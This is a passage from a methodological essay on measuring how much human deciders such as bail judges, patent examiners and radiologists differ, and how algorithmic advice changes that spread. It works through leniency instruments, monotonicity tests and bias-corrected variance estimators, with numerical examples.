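Suppose half the judges have a weight of 0.2 and half 0.8, so the average is still 0.5, and the algorithm rates defendants 20 points higher than the judges do. The first term is 0.34 × 36, or 12.2, and the second is 0.09 × 400, or 36. The standard deviation rises from 6 points to 6.9 instead of falling to 3. Which judge gets the case now matters more, but only because some judges have moved much further towards the algorithm than others. The spread would grow whether the algorithm was right or wrong.

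### Telling the explanations apart

Since the spread alone can't identify its cause, an office needs other measurements. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Why the spread fell | Override rate | Response to facts the algorithm lacks | Spread at a given score | Effect of deliberately varied advice | Value of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders average in the score | Falls | Weaker | Narrower at clear scores, unchanged at borderline ones | Decisions move with the advice | Mixed, because good reasons and quirks lose equal weight |
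| Better shared information | Can rise or fall | As strong or stronger | Narrower, including at borderline scores | Small, if deciders check the advice | Should improve |
| Fear of blame | Falls | Weaker | Narrower whenever there is a recommendation | Decisions move even if the advice adds no information | High for those that remain, but deciders forgo other useful ones |
| Common policy | Depends on whether policy and algorithm agree | Strong for facts the policy names | Narrower even before deciders see the score | None | Depends on the policy |
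| Different cases | Changes with the caseload | Unchanged for similar cases | Unchanged, if the score captures what changed | None | Unchanged for similar cases |
| Release rate near 100% | Depends on why the rate rose | Unchanged on the probit scale | Narrower in points, unchanged on the probit scale | Depends on why the rate rose | Depends on why the rate rose |

These are predictions for simple cases, and a real reform may combine several of them. The override rate is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. It falls both when judges average in the score and when they fear blame, and it can also fall after a policy change unrelated to the algorithm. Measuring the spread at a given score takes little more work, since an office can group its cases by score and compare judges within each group. Assignment is still random within each group as long as the score depends only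 on the file.

Deciders' response to facts that the algorithm lacks is harder to measure, because the database usually lacks them too. Researchers can study it indirectly when the algorithm's scores are faulty. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child maltreatment hotline whose tool sometimes displayed an incorrect estimate of risk. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. People who gave every score the same weight wouldn't have done this, so something other than the displayed score must have been guiding them.

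Researchers can measure w directly by deliberately varying the advice. If two groups of deciders get different scores for the same case, under the averaging model their final ratings should differ by w times the difference in the scores. Choi and colleagues randomly gave participants either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio as the AI's recommendation. The participants' final choices differed by about 37% of the difference between the two portfolios. If judges responded to the same degree, their personal differences would shrink by about 37%, rather than by half.

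Adherence alone does not show whether advice influenced a decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) classifies deciders' responses by what they would do under each possible recommendation and under none. Someone who would hire an applicant regardless "ignores" the advice, although a log would record agreement whenever the algorithm recommended hiring. Someone who would follow the advice in either direction "complies", and the two responses can be told apart only by varying the advice.

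Averaging and fear of blame have much the same pattern in the table. To tell them apart, an office could hold the advice constant and change how much blame deciders risk by contradicting it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a change that might do this. When a radiologist overlooked a bleed that the AI had flagged, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan once before seeing the AI's result. But reading the scan first could complicate the comparison, because the radiologist may also form a firmer opinion, which would lower w.

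Measuring the value of overrides requires data on outcomes, many of which are missing because of selective labels, though random assignment allows some estimates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research on criminal courts that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. If the spread in a bail court fell sharply soon after the court adopted one, changes in the policy, the cases and the release rate would be the first things to check.

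### Whether less variation is better

Many people would welcome a narrower spread whatever caused it. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote Robert Jackson, a former US attorney general, who told Congress in 1940 that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on the personality of the judge. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. An algorithm that only advises removes less noise than one that decides. Still, a defendant seems to gain nothing from b_j, which by definition has nothing to do with the case.

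But some of the variation between deciders reflects differences in skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia and estimated that skill can explain 39% of the variation in their decisions. Radiologists seem to regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so those who are less able to tell which patients have pneumonia sensibly diagnose it more often. If a hospital made them match their more skilled colleagues' rate, they would miss more cases. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* reports that uniform diagnosis rates could make outcomes worse overall, and Chan and colleagues find that policies to improve skill do better than uniform guidelines. Training might also bring radiologists' rates closer together, but it would do so by making their diagnoses more accurate.

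How an institution achieves consistency also matters. In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, Legomsky asks whether asylum courts could become much more consistent without giving up too much. According to WashU, Legomsky feared that politicians would try to control the adjudicators, perhaps by firing those officials saw as outliers, further weakening their independence. An algorithm makes such pressure easier to apply because an agency can count how often each person overrides it. This is a stronger argument against punishing people for overrides than against giving them advice.

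Another objection is that a common algorithm leads everyone to make the same mistakes. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that if many legal institutions rely on one system, their failures will be correlated and different interpretations will be overlooked. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine such worries mainly in hiring and find most of them weak. The best-known worry is that a single algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. They answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without one, no matter how many algorithms employers use.

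That answer doesn't apply to decisions without a fixed number of places, such as disability benefits. If each decider has an independent 50% chance of approving a borderline claim, someone who can apply twice has a 75% chance of success. If all deciders follow the same rule, a second application gets the same result as the first. Hedden and Raghavan accept the arithmetic but point out that, in hiring, it assumes more jobs. In a benefits office, it would mean more approved claims, which is good or bad depending on whether the claimants deserve them.

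They take the loss of information more seriously. Different algorithms can correct one another's errors, and they try out kinds of candidate that a single algorithm would pass over. A single system combining them all could do at least as well, but it's unclear whether this is practical. The same is largely true of people. A bail court learns how a certain kind of defendant behaves only if some judge releases a few such defendants. Second opinions also lose value when reviewers share their errors. Arbuzov calculates that if the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their judgments reduces bias only about as much as averaging those of 1.1 independent evaluators.

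The arguments for and against variation mostly concern different terms of the model. The case for equal treatment is strongest against b_j, the judge's personal tendency, while the case for discretion rests on the part of c_i that the algorithm lacks. A judge who averages their own estimate with the algorithm's score shrinks both by the same factor. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants' habit of using a constant weight increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In another of the experiments, showing people which features the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%. Steering people away from averaging, and toward departing from the algorithm only on the basis of what they alone knew, was the most effective change and cut errors by 34%. A judge who did this perfectly would start from the score and adjust it only for facts it had missed, so the personal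 tendency would disappear and the tattoo or the remorse would keep its full weight.

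## Testing the assignment and using leniency as an instrument

A gap between two judges' release rates reflects the judges only if neither got easier cases. Researchers determine this mainly from how the court assigns cases, and they can partly check it in the records. Where assignment is random, they can also use the gap to estimate how a decision affects the person concerned, including some outcomes that selective labels hide. This estimate needs two further assumptions, and algorithmic advice can undermine both.

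### Who could have had the case

The assignment procedure determines which deciders researchers can compare. At the US Patent Office, many art units assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, and others give each new application to the first available examiner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't know who was available on a given day, so they compare examiners within the same art unit and year, assuming that staff change slowly. In a regression, they do this by including an indicator for every combination of unit and year, and they call these indicators *necessary controls*.

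Chyn and colleagues study bail hearings in Miami-Dade County, Florida, from 2006 to 2014. A single judge handled the weekday hearings, so they use only the weekend hearings, which rotated among a larger group of judges. All defendants heard on a shift got the same judge. Ten shifts of 50 defendants therefore provide ten random draws rather than 500, and the margin of error has to allow for that.

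Researchers then run *balance tests*, which check whether characteristics fixed before assignment are similar across deciders. In Miami, nine facts about defendants and their charges strongly predict who goes free. Their joint F statistic is 1,160, and it would be close to 1 if the facts predicted nothing. The same facts barely predict whether the defendant got a lenient judge (F = 1.3), and chance alone would produce a relationship this strong about one time in five.

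This version of the test is good at finding imbalances that are correlated with leniency. It could miss one judge getting unusually young defendants and another getting unusually old ones, if neither judge is especially lenient. Comparing each characteristic across all the judges can catch that too. An office that wants to measure the spread should run both tests, since either kind of imbalance can distort a decider effect.

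A balance test can also pass because there is too little data to detect an imbalance. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues check eight characteristics of patent applications and find no significant imbalance at the 5% level in seven of them. The estimate for earlier venture capital funding is close to zero and fairly precise. But the best indicator of an application's quality is probably whether a foreign office approved the same invention, and few firms had applied abroad. The confidence interval for European approval runs from about −40 to +43 percentage points, which is wider than the effects they later estimate. The case for random assignment here rests more on the Patent Office's procedures than on these tests.

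Some offices that officially use rotation depart from it in practice. If one judge hears all the domestic violence cases, researchers have to compare judges within each type of case, or drop that type. Judges may swap shifts to avoid a difficult hearing, so researchers should attribute each case to the judge originally scheduled. Lawyers may delay or refile a case until a lenient judge is sitting, a practice known as judge shopping. Lawyers in Miami had little time to do this because the court usually assigned a judge within 24 hours of the arrest.

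Even with random assignment, the comparison can be biased if people withdraw once they learn that their judge is strict, as some asylum applicants do. Suppose two judges each get 100 claims, and the strict judge would grant 20 while the lenient one would grant 50. If 30 people with weak claims withdraw from the strict judge's list, that judge grants 20 of the remaining 70, or 29%, and the gap between the judges' grant rates appears to be 21 percentage points instead of 30. Researchers can avoid this by counting every assigned claim, including those that people later withdrew or settled.

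### From leniency to the effect of a decision

In the Miami data, 41% of released defendants were eventually convicted, compared with 67% of those detained. Release may help people avoid conviction, for instance by removing the pressure to plead guilty in order to get home. But judges choose whom to release, and the defendants they release may have been less likely to be convicted anyway.

Random assignment offers a way to separate the two. Judges A and C from the earlier example release 80% and 60% of comparable defendants. Suppose that 50% of all A's defendants are later convicted and 56% of all C's, whether released or not. The caseloads are alike, so the 6-point difference must come from the judges. If it comes entirely from the extra releases, the effect of release is

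(50% − 56%) / (80% − 60%) = −0.30

or a 30-point fall in the chance of conviction for each additional person released. Leniency here is an *instrument*, something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. With many judges, the method in effect does this for every pair and averages the results, with more weight on pairs that are further apart in leniency. A decider's tendency to override an algorithm can serve as an instrument in the same way.

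The estimate applies only to *compliers*, the defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain. In Miami, compliers faced an average of 1.0 charges, compared with 1.6 for all defendants. Only 28% of compliers faced a felony charge and 5% a violent charge, compared with 52% and 21% of all defendants. These differences show that the judge's influence was mostly limited to minor cases. An office could repeat the calculation after it introduces an algorithm to see where its deciders still disagree.

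The same comparison partly overcomes the problem of selective labels. Suppose that 16 of the 80 people A releases miss a court date, as do 9 of the 60 people C releases. If A would release everyone C would, plus 20 more, then those 20 account for the 7 additional missed dates, a rate of 35%. The court learns how some of the people C detains would have behaved if released, even though it never observes this for C's own detainees. It still knows nothing about how the 20 in every 100 whom both judges would detain would have behaved.

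### When the decider changes more than the decision

Dividing one difference by the other works only if judges affect convictions through release alone, which is called the *exclusion* assumption. It fails if, for example, bail judges also decide who gets a public defender. Suppose A appoints one for 30 more defendants in every 100 than C does, and each appointment lowers the chance of conviction by 10 points. The public defenders then account for 3 of the 6 points separating the judges' conviction rates, so release lowers the chance of conviction by 15 points rather than 30.

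A weaker condition, *average exclusion*, is enough. Judges can differ in how often they appoint lawyers as long as this is unrelated to how often they release people. Researchers can check this if the court records appointments, but Chyn and colleagues had no such data for Miami. For patents, the main worry is the examiner's speed, since a quick answer may help a startup even if it's a refusal.

If an office only wants to know how much its deciders' decisions differ, random assignment is enough. A judge who also appoints more lawyers doesn't invalidate that comparison, because appointing them adds, if anything, to the judge's influence.

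### Do deciders rank cases alike?

The 35% figure depends on A releasing everyone whom C would release. This assumption, called *monotonicity*, is that a decider who is more lenient overall would say yes in every case where a stricter one would. It implies that all deciders rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues doubt that this holds for patents, where examiners assess usefulness, novelty and non-obviousness and probably weigh them differently.

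If monotonicity fails badly, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose that 30 defendants in every 100 would be released only by A and 10 only by C, the stricter judge, which again gives a gap of 20 points. The 10 whom only the stricter judge would release are called *defiers*. Release lowers the chance of conviction by 10 points for the 30 and by 60 points for the 10. Assignment to A therefore prevents 3 convictions in the first group but adds 6 in the second, so A's defendants have 3 more convictions per 100 than C's. Dividing this difference by the 20-point gap gives an estimated effect of +15 points, although release lowers the chance of conviction in both groups.

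Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, propose a weaker condition, *average monotonicity*. For each defendant, the judges who would release that person must be, on average, at least as lenient as the judges who would not. Suppose Judges A, B and C release 80%, 70% and 60% of defendants. A defendant whom A and C would release but B would detain violates strict monotonicity, because B is more lenient than C. Average monotonicity just holds, since both groups average 70%, and this defendant gets no weight in the estimate. A defendant whom only C would release violates average monotonicity too, because C's rate is 60% and A and B average 75%.

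They also propose a joint test of exclusion and strict monotonicity. If two judges rank defendants alike and release 60% and 62% of them, they treat only 2 in every 100 differently. Apart from chance, their defendants' conviction rates can then differ by at most 2 points, and judges with the same release rate must have the same conviction rate. The test fits a flexible curve to the judges' release and conviction rates. It rejects the assumptions if the conviction rate changes faster than the release rate anywhere on the curve, or if the judges lie further from the curve than chance allows.

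Chyn and colleagues run this test on 91,282 Miami cases heard by 146 judges and reject the assumptions at the 1% level, because judges with similar release rates had different conviction rates. The test doesn't show whether exclusion or monotonicity fails. To test average monotonicity, they check whether judges who are lenient overall are also lenient with each type of defendant. The estimated relationship is positive in every group they examine, but for violent charges it is only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.31 for all cases. Judges who are lenient overall may therefore be no more lenient than others with people accused of violence.

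Frandsen and colleagues point out that comparing groups in this way can't detect a failure of exclusion. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2025) test random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity together on Philadelphia court data in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*. In the paper's 2024 version, they reject the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. For such cases, they suggest assuming a common ranking only among judges who share characteristics such as race and party.

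Most of these tests are indirect because only one judge decides each case. Appeal panels are an exception. Chyn and colleagues describe a study by Henrik Sigstad of panels in four judicial settings. The judges often ranked cases differently, so strict monotonicity failed in all four settings. Violations of average monotonicity were much less frequent, and the bias they caused was probably small.

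### Radiologists who differ in skill

The problem was much worse among the radiologists Chan and colleagues studied at the US Veterans Health Administration, where emergency X-rays went to whoever was on call. The study covers 4.66 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read between 1999 and 2015. It counts a case as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and got one within the next ten days.

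Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of pneumonia diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raises the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. If both ranked X-rays alike, the second would diagnose everyone the first did, plus about 3 more patients in every 100. The number of missed cases could fall by up to 3, but it couldn't rise. But radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. A researcher who used their leniency as an instrument would conclude that diagnosing pneumonia, which usually means giving antibiotics, makes people more likely to come back with it.

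Sicker patients might explain this if they tended to go to radiologists who diagnose more. Chan and colleagues find small imbalances in the full sample, but their main results hold in a subset of hospitals where patients' ages were well balanced. They also can't see patients who went elsewhere after a missed diagnosis, so they repeat the analysis for veterans who use only this health system and reach similar results.

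They explain the pattern with a model in which radiologists differ in skill and in how they weigh mistakes. Skill is the correlation between a radiologist's reading and the patient's true condition, and it ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treats a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists diagnose more often. This links skill to leniency, which violates average monotonicity as well as strict monotonicity.

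Skill explains 78% of the variation in outcomes, twice its share of the variation in decisions. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, those at the 10th and 90th percentiles of miss rates differ by 0.7 percentage points in how often they miss pneumonia, in a setting where few patients have it. A hospital that tracked only diagnosis rates would not detect this difference, which matters to patients.

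### Keeping a case's own decision out of its instrument

Researchers can't observe a decider's true leniency, so they estimate it from past decisions. The simplest estimate, the share of cases the decider granted, includes the case under study. If an examiner has ten applications, each approval raises the examiner's grant rate by 10 percentage points. A startup with an excellent invention is likely to win approval, which makes its examiner look more lenient. The startup would also have filed more patents later even without the approval. Measured leniency is then related to the quality of the application, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

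*Two-stage least squares*, the standard method for instruments, has exactly this flaw when it uses an indicator for each decider. Its first stage estimates every decider's leniency from all the cases, and its second stage relates outcomes to those estimates. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the resulting bias:

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ bias of the plain comparison / ((1 − R²) × E[F])

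The plain comparison is an ordinary regression of outcomes on decisions. R² is the share of the variation in decisions that depends on who decides, after the necessary controls, and is usually small. E[F] is the expected F statistic for differences between deciders. If deciders don't differ at all, E[F] equals 1 and the method is as biased as the plain comparison.

Leaving each case out of its own decider's average seems to solve the problem. The older *jackknife* estimator does this, but it then adjusts for the office by subtracting the office's average, which still includes the case. This brings the bias back, usually in the opposite direction. Its size is the two-stage bias multiplied by

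−E[F] × L / ((E[F] − 1) × K − L)

where K is the number of decider indicators and L the number of controls. Take 20 art units with six examiners each, observed for five years. One examiner in each unit serves as the reference, so there are 100 indicators and 100 unit-by-year controls. With an E[F] of 6, the jackknife's bias is 1.5 times as large as the two-stage bias. With only 10 controls it would be about an eighth as large.

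The *unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator*, or UJIVE, estimates the decider effect directly. It first adjusts the assignment data for office and period, then estimates how deciders differ using every case except the one in question, so that case's decision doesn't enter its own instrument. If an office assigns cases in batches, researchers have to leave out the whole batch, because people arrested on the same night may be alike. In Miami, Chyn and colleagues estimated that release lowered the chance of conviction by 29 points when they left out single cases and by 43 points when they left out whole shifts, although the second estimate has a margin of error from 3 to 83 points.

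Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues try UJIVE on 32,514 startups' first patent applications, using data from an earlier study by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist. Examiners approved 65% of them. The table shows the estimated effect of approval in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Effect on the chance that the firm later | UJIVE | Two-stage, examiner indicators | Two-stage, original study's leniency measure | Plain comparison |
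|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files another application | 17.3 (5.5) | 23.2 (1.6) | 26.5 (2.3) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| Wins another patent | 25.9 (5.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.0 (2.0) | 22.3 (0.5) |
| Has a later patent cited | 18.3 (4.9) | 17.3 (1.4) | 21.0 (2.0) | 16.4 (0.5) |

In every row, the two-stage estimate with examiner indicators lies close to the plain comparison, as the formula predicts. Its standard errors are less than a third of UJIVE's and overstate its precision. UJIVE's margin of error for further applications runs from about 6 to 28 points, which includes all the other estimates in that row. The re-analysis therefore doesn't show that the original conclusions were wrong. Approval still seems to help startups patent more, but the size of the effect is less certain than the older methods suggest.

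### What algorithmic advice changes

An algorithm can undermine monotonicity if some deciders follow it more than others, or follow it only for certain cases. Suppose half of all defendants have low risk scores and half have high ones, and the algorithm recommends release for everyone with a low score. Judge A ignores it. Judge C follows it for low scores but not for high ones:

| Share released | Judge A | Judge C before | Judge C after |
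|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| High scores | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| All defendants | 80% | 60% | 70% |

A is still more lenient overall, but C now releases the 10% of low-score defendants whom A would detain. If these are the only two judges, average monotonicity fails too. Researchers can detect this by comparing judges' release rates within each band of scores. They can then estimate effects separately for each band, though with fewer cases per judge. Advice can also make monotonicity more plausible, if all the deciders adopt the algorithm's ranking and differ only in the cutoff they use.

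The exclusion restriction may fail when a tool changes more than the yes-or-no decision. Some bail tools also recommend conditions such as in-person check-ins with an officer. If lenient judges accept these conditions more often, their defendants differ from other judges' defendants in supervision as well as in release, and the estimate mixes the two effects. Court-date reminders texted to every defendant don't cause this problem within a given period, because defendants get them whichever judge they have. The reminders would distort a comparison that pooled cases from before and after the tool arrived without controlling for the period.

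The instrument also depends on the human influence that an office may be trying to track. If deciders converge, for whatever reason, fewer cases depend on who decides them. With *m* cases per decider, a between-decider spread of σ and a remaining variance of *v* in the decisions, the formulas of Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues imply that

E[F] ≈ 1 + mσ²/v

Take 100 cases per decider and a *v* of 0.2, which is typical when deciders release about 70% of people:

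| Spread | E[F] | Share of the plain comparison's bias left in two-stage least squares | Cases needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6.0 | 18% | 1× |
| 5 points | 2.25 | 45% | 4× |
| 2.5 points | 1.31 | 76% | 16× |

UJIVE avoids most of this bias but not the loss of precision, and the last column understates that loss because it treats leniency as known. If all the judges in a court follow the algorithm, there are no differences between them that the court can use to learn whether the algorithm is right. Even before that point, estimates from different years become hard to compare, because as judges agree on more cases, the compliers may be different kinds of people.

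Chyn and colleagues advise against the common practice of discarding results when the F statistic is below 10. In their simulations with weak instruments, the confidence intervals for results that passed this cutoff missed the true effect about half the time, instead of the intended 5%. In an office adopting an algorithm, the cutoff would also tend to exclude the periods in which deciders had converged.

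The F statistic depends on caseload as well as on how much deciders differ, so a low value does not mean that deciders have little influence. With a spread of 5 points, doubling the caseload from 100 to 200 per decider raises E[F] from 2.25 to 3.5, although the deciders differ no more than before. An office that wants to track human influence over time has to estimate the spread rather than rely on F.

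## Estimating the spread without overstating it

The simplest estimate of the spread, the variance of the judges' observed release rates, is too large because even judges with the same leniency will have somewhat different release rates by chance. This estimate is called the *plug-in variance* because it uses the observed rates in place of the true leniencies. The excess grows as judges hear fewer cases, so a change in caseloads can hide a change in how much the judges' leniency varies.

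### Fifty judges before and after an algorithm

Judge *j*'s observed release rate, p̂(j), is the true leniency p(j) plus a sampling error. If the judge hears *n* separate cases, the variance of that error is p(j)(1 − p(j))/n. The error is unrelated to the leniency, so the variances add up:

expected plug-in variance = σ² + average sampling variance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derive the same formula for a different problem, estimating how much an AI model's accuracy varies between groups of people.

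Suppose a court has 50 judges who hear 200 cases each and release 60% of defendants on average. Their true leniencies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, or a variance of 25 squared points. The sampling variance of each judge's release rate is 0.6 × 0.4/200 = 0.0012, or 12 squared points. The plug-in variance is therefore about 37 squared points, which gives a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

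The court then introduces an algorithm, and the true standard deviation falls to 3 points. The analyst has only 100 cases per judge from the new period, so the sampling variance doubles to 24. Adding the true variance of 9 gives a plug-in variance of 33, whose square root is 5.7 points. An analyst who compares 6.1 with 5.7 will report that the spread fell by 6%, when the true spread fell by 40%. If the judges had become identical, the plug-in figure would still have been 4.9 points.

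The gap between the most and least lenient judge has the same problem. If the leniency of 50 judges follows a bell curve, the gap averages about 4.5 standard deviations. The observed gap would be around 27 points before the algorithm and 26 after, although the true gaps are about 22.5 and 13.5. Lum and colleagues simulated several such measures, including this gap, and all of them overstated the true differences. They prefer the variance because a simple formula gives its excess, which makes it easy to correct.

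### Removing the sampling error

The simplest correction is to estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, gives this version, where s_j is the standard error of judge *j*'s release rate and p̄ is the average of the judges' rates:

σ̂² = (1/J) Σ_j [(p̂(j) − p̄)² − s_j²]

In the example, this gives 37 − 12 = 25 before the algorithm and 33 − 24 = 9 after. Taking square roots recovers the true figures of 5 and 3 points, apart from chance. When there are few judges, the formula subtracts slightly too much, and multiplying s_j² by (J − 1)/J corrects this. The best estimate of s_j² is p̂(j)(1 − p̂(j)) divided by *n* − 1 rather than *n*, which matters in small samples.

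Another method doesn't need standard errors. The analyst divides each judge's cases at random into halves A and B, calculates a release rate for each half, and takes the covariance between the two rates across judges:

σ̂² = (1/J) Σ_j (p̂_A(j) − p̄_A)(p̂_B(j) − p̄_B)

A lenient judge will tend to have a high rate in both halves of their cases, but luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so sampling error adds nothing to the covariance on average. Before the algorithm, with 100 cases in each half, the plug-in variance is 49, of which 25 is real spread between judges and 24 is sampling error. The covariance between the halves is 25. The same method works for decisions that aren't yes or no, such as the amount of bail. The estimate depends somewhat on how the cases were split, so it is best to repeat the split many times and average the results.

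A *leave-out estimator* compares each case with all the judge's other cases, instead of comparing one half with another. If a judge released 6 of 10 defendants, the plug-in method squares 0.6 to get 0.36. This is the same as multiplying every decision by every decision and averaging the 100 products. The excess comes from the ten products that multiply a decision by itself. Without them, 30 of the remaining 90 products equal 1, so the average is 0.333. The difference of 0.027 is 0.6 × 0.4/9, the squared standard error from the subtraction method. The leave-out and subtraction corrections are the same when there is nothing to control for.

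Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2019), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, extend this idea to regressions with many controls. Write y_i for the decision in case *i*, and ŷ_−i for the decision that the regression predicts when it omits that case. Their estimator is

σ̂² = plug-in variance − Σ_i B_i v̂_i, where v̂_i = y_i (y_i − ŷ_−i)

B_i measures how strongly the noise in case *i* affects the plug-in variance, and depends only on who heard which cases and on the controls. The term v̂_i estimates the variance of that noise. This estimate is correct on average because the prediction doesn't use case *i*, so the decision and the prediction error share only that case's noise.

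Kline and colleagues tested the leave-out estimator on wage data from the Veneto region of Italy, with firms in the place of deciders. They kept workers' real moves among 42,489 firms and simulated new wages 1,000 times. The true variance of the firms' effects on pay was 0.0240. The leave-out estimates averaged 0.0239, while the plug-in estimates averaged 0.0352, which is 47% too high. An older correction, which assumes that every observation is equally noisy, averaged 0.0336 and removed little of the excess.

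That assumption is doubtful for judges too. The variance of a single release decision is 0.24 at a release rate of 60% but only 0.09 at 90%. Using the same variance for every judge will therefore give misleading results if the judges with small caseloads also have unusual release rates.

In the actual Veneto wage data, the choice of estimator reversed the comparison between older and younger workers. The plug-in variance of firm effects was larger for older workers than for younger ones (0.0415 and 0.0368), while the leave-out estimate was slightly smaller (0.0204 and 0.0218). The confidence intervals for the leave-out estimates overlap, so it is unclear which group has the larger variance, but the difference between the plug-in estimates came mostly from noise.

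### Controls, moves and shared shifts

Subtracting squared standard errors works when the judges' estimates are independent. Adding controls often makes them dependent. A standard regression, for example, compares every judge with one reference judge, whose sampling error then enters all the other estimates. In the 50-judge court, each squared standard error becomes 12 + 12 = 24. But the reference judge's error shifts the other 49 estimates together, so it adds nothing to the variance among them, which is still 37. Subtracting 24 leaves 13, or a spread of 3.6 points instead of 5. The leave-out formula avoids this mistake because B_i accounts for noise that judges share.

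Controls for office and period can also leave too little data. Kline and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimator exists for every such variance only if the regression can still estimate all its effects after any one observation is dropped. This condition fails if a judge has only one case. It also fails if a judge was the only one on duty in some period and most of what is known about that judge comes from one case in another period.

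Moves between offices raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose two courthouses have 25 judges each, and an analyst wants one spread for all 50. The analyst can distinguish lenient judges from easier cases only by using the release rates of judges who have worked in both courthouses. If one visiting judge heard 50 cases in each, the comparison between the courthouses depends on those 100 cases, and its standard error is 9.8 points. That error shifts the estimates for all the judges in one courthouse relative to the other, and on average it adds about 24 squared points to the plug-in variance, nearly as much as the true variance of 25.

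Kline and colleagues had to cut the Veneto sample from 73,933 firms to 42,489 so that no comparison depended on a single worker. Even after a stricter version of this step, few workers moved between two groups of firms that employed older workers. In simulations of that sample, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true variance only 88% of the time, while an interval designed for such weakly connected groups contained it 96% of the time. For a court, it is usually simpler to estimate the spread within each courthouse and then average.

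Cases that arrive together can also inflate the estimated spread between judges. Suppose each judge's 200 cases come from four shifts of 50, and the share of defendants whom an average judge would release varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 5 points. A judge who happens to get easy shifts will look lenient. This adds about 25/4, or 6 squared points, to the variance between judges, which the usual standard errors don't account for. After correcting for sampling error with those standard errors, the estimated spread is 5.6 points when the true spread is 5. If each judge has only two shifts after the algorithm is introduced, the estimate for that period is 4.6 points when the true spread is 3, so the spread appears to fall by 17% rather than 40%.

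The remedy, as with leniency instruments, is to leave out the whole shift. In the split-sample method, all cases from a shift must go in the same half. In six years of Veneto wages, Kline and colleagues found that leaving out one year of a worker's pay barely changed the estimate, from 0.0304 to 0.0296. Leaving out the worker's entire time at the firm lowered it to 0.0243.

### Shrinking individual judges' estimates

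An office may also want to know how lenient a particular judge is. The observed release rate is unbiased but noisy, and the most extreme rates are usually extreme partly by luck. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage* moves each judge's rate towards the average, and moves it further when the judge has fewer cases. Walters describes three steps: estimate each judge's rate and its standard error, use all of them to estimate how the true leniencies are distributed, and then combine that distribution with each judge's own rate. If the leniencies follow a bell curve, the result is

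shrunken estimate = p̄ + w_j (p̂(j) − p̄), where w_j = σ²/(σ² + s_j²)

Before the algorithm, the weight is 25/37, or 0.68, so a judge who released 70% of defendants gets an estimate of 66.8%. Afterwards, the weight is 9/33, or 0.27, and the same observed rate gives 62.7%. Shrinkage lowers the average squared error from 12 to 8.1 before the algorithm and from 24 to 6.5 after it. Walters points out that this kind of shrinkage reduces the total squared error even if the true leniencies don't follow a bell curve.

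The variance of the shrunken estimates understates the true spread among judges. With equal caseloads, it is w²(σ² + s²), which simplifies to wσ² and is less than σ² because w is below 1. It leaves out the uncertainty that remains about each judge, which is 8.1 squared points before the algorithm. Adding this to the shrunken variance of 16.9 gives the true variance of 25. Auerbach and Sobel keep this uncertainty in their study of asylum judges by calculating a distribution of plausible values for each judge's disparity and agreement, rather than a single shrunken number.

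| Standard deviation between judges | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True leniencies | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | −40% |
| Observed release rates (plug-in) | 6.1 | 5.7 | −6% |
| Shrunken estimates | 4.1 | 1.6 | −62% |
| Corrected variance, on average | 5.0 | 3.0 | −40% |

Shrinkage exaggerates the fall in this example because the second period has a smaller spread and fewer cases, and each lowers the weight. If the true spread had stayed at 5 points while caseloads halved, the shrunken estimates would still have moved closer together.

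### Using leniency to predict something else

Researchers often put decider effects into a regression, for example to test whether judges who were strict before the algorithm arrived now override it more often. Noise in the measured leniency makes the relationship look weaker than it is. With the figures above, the estimated slope would be 68% of its true size if the analyst measured leniency in the first period, and 27% if in the second.

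A common remedy is to use the shrunken estimates instead. This works if every judge's estimate is equally precise. If precision varies, the remedy generally fails unless precision is unrelated to both the true effects and the outcome, according to Chen, Gu and Kwon (2026) in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*. They name many studies that use it, including the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang.

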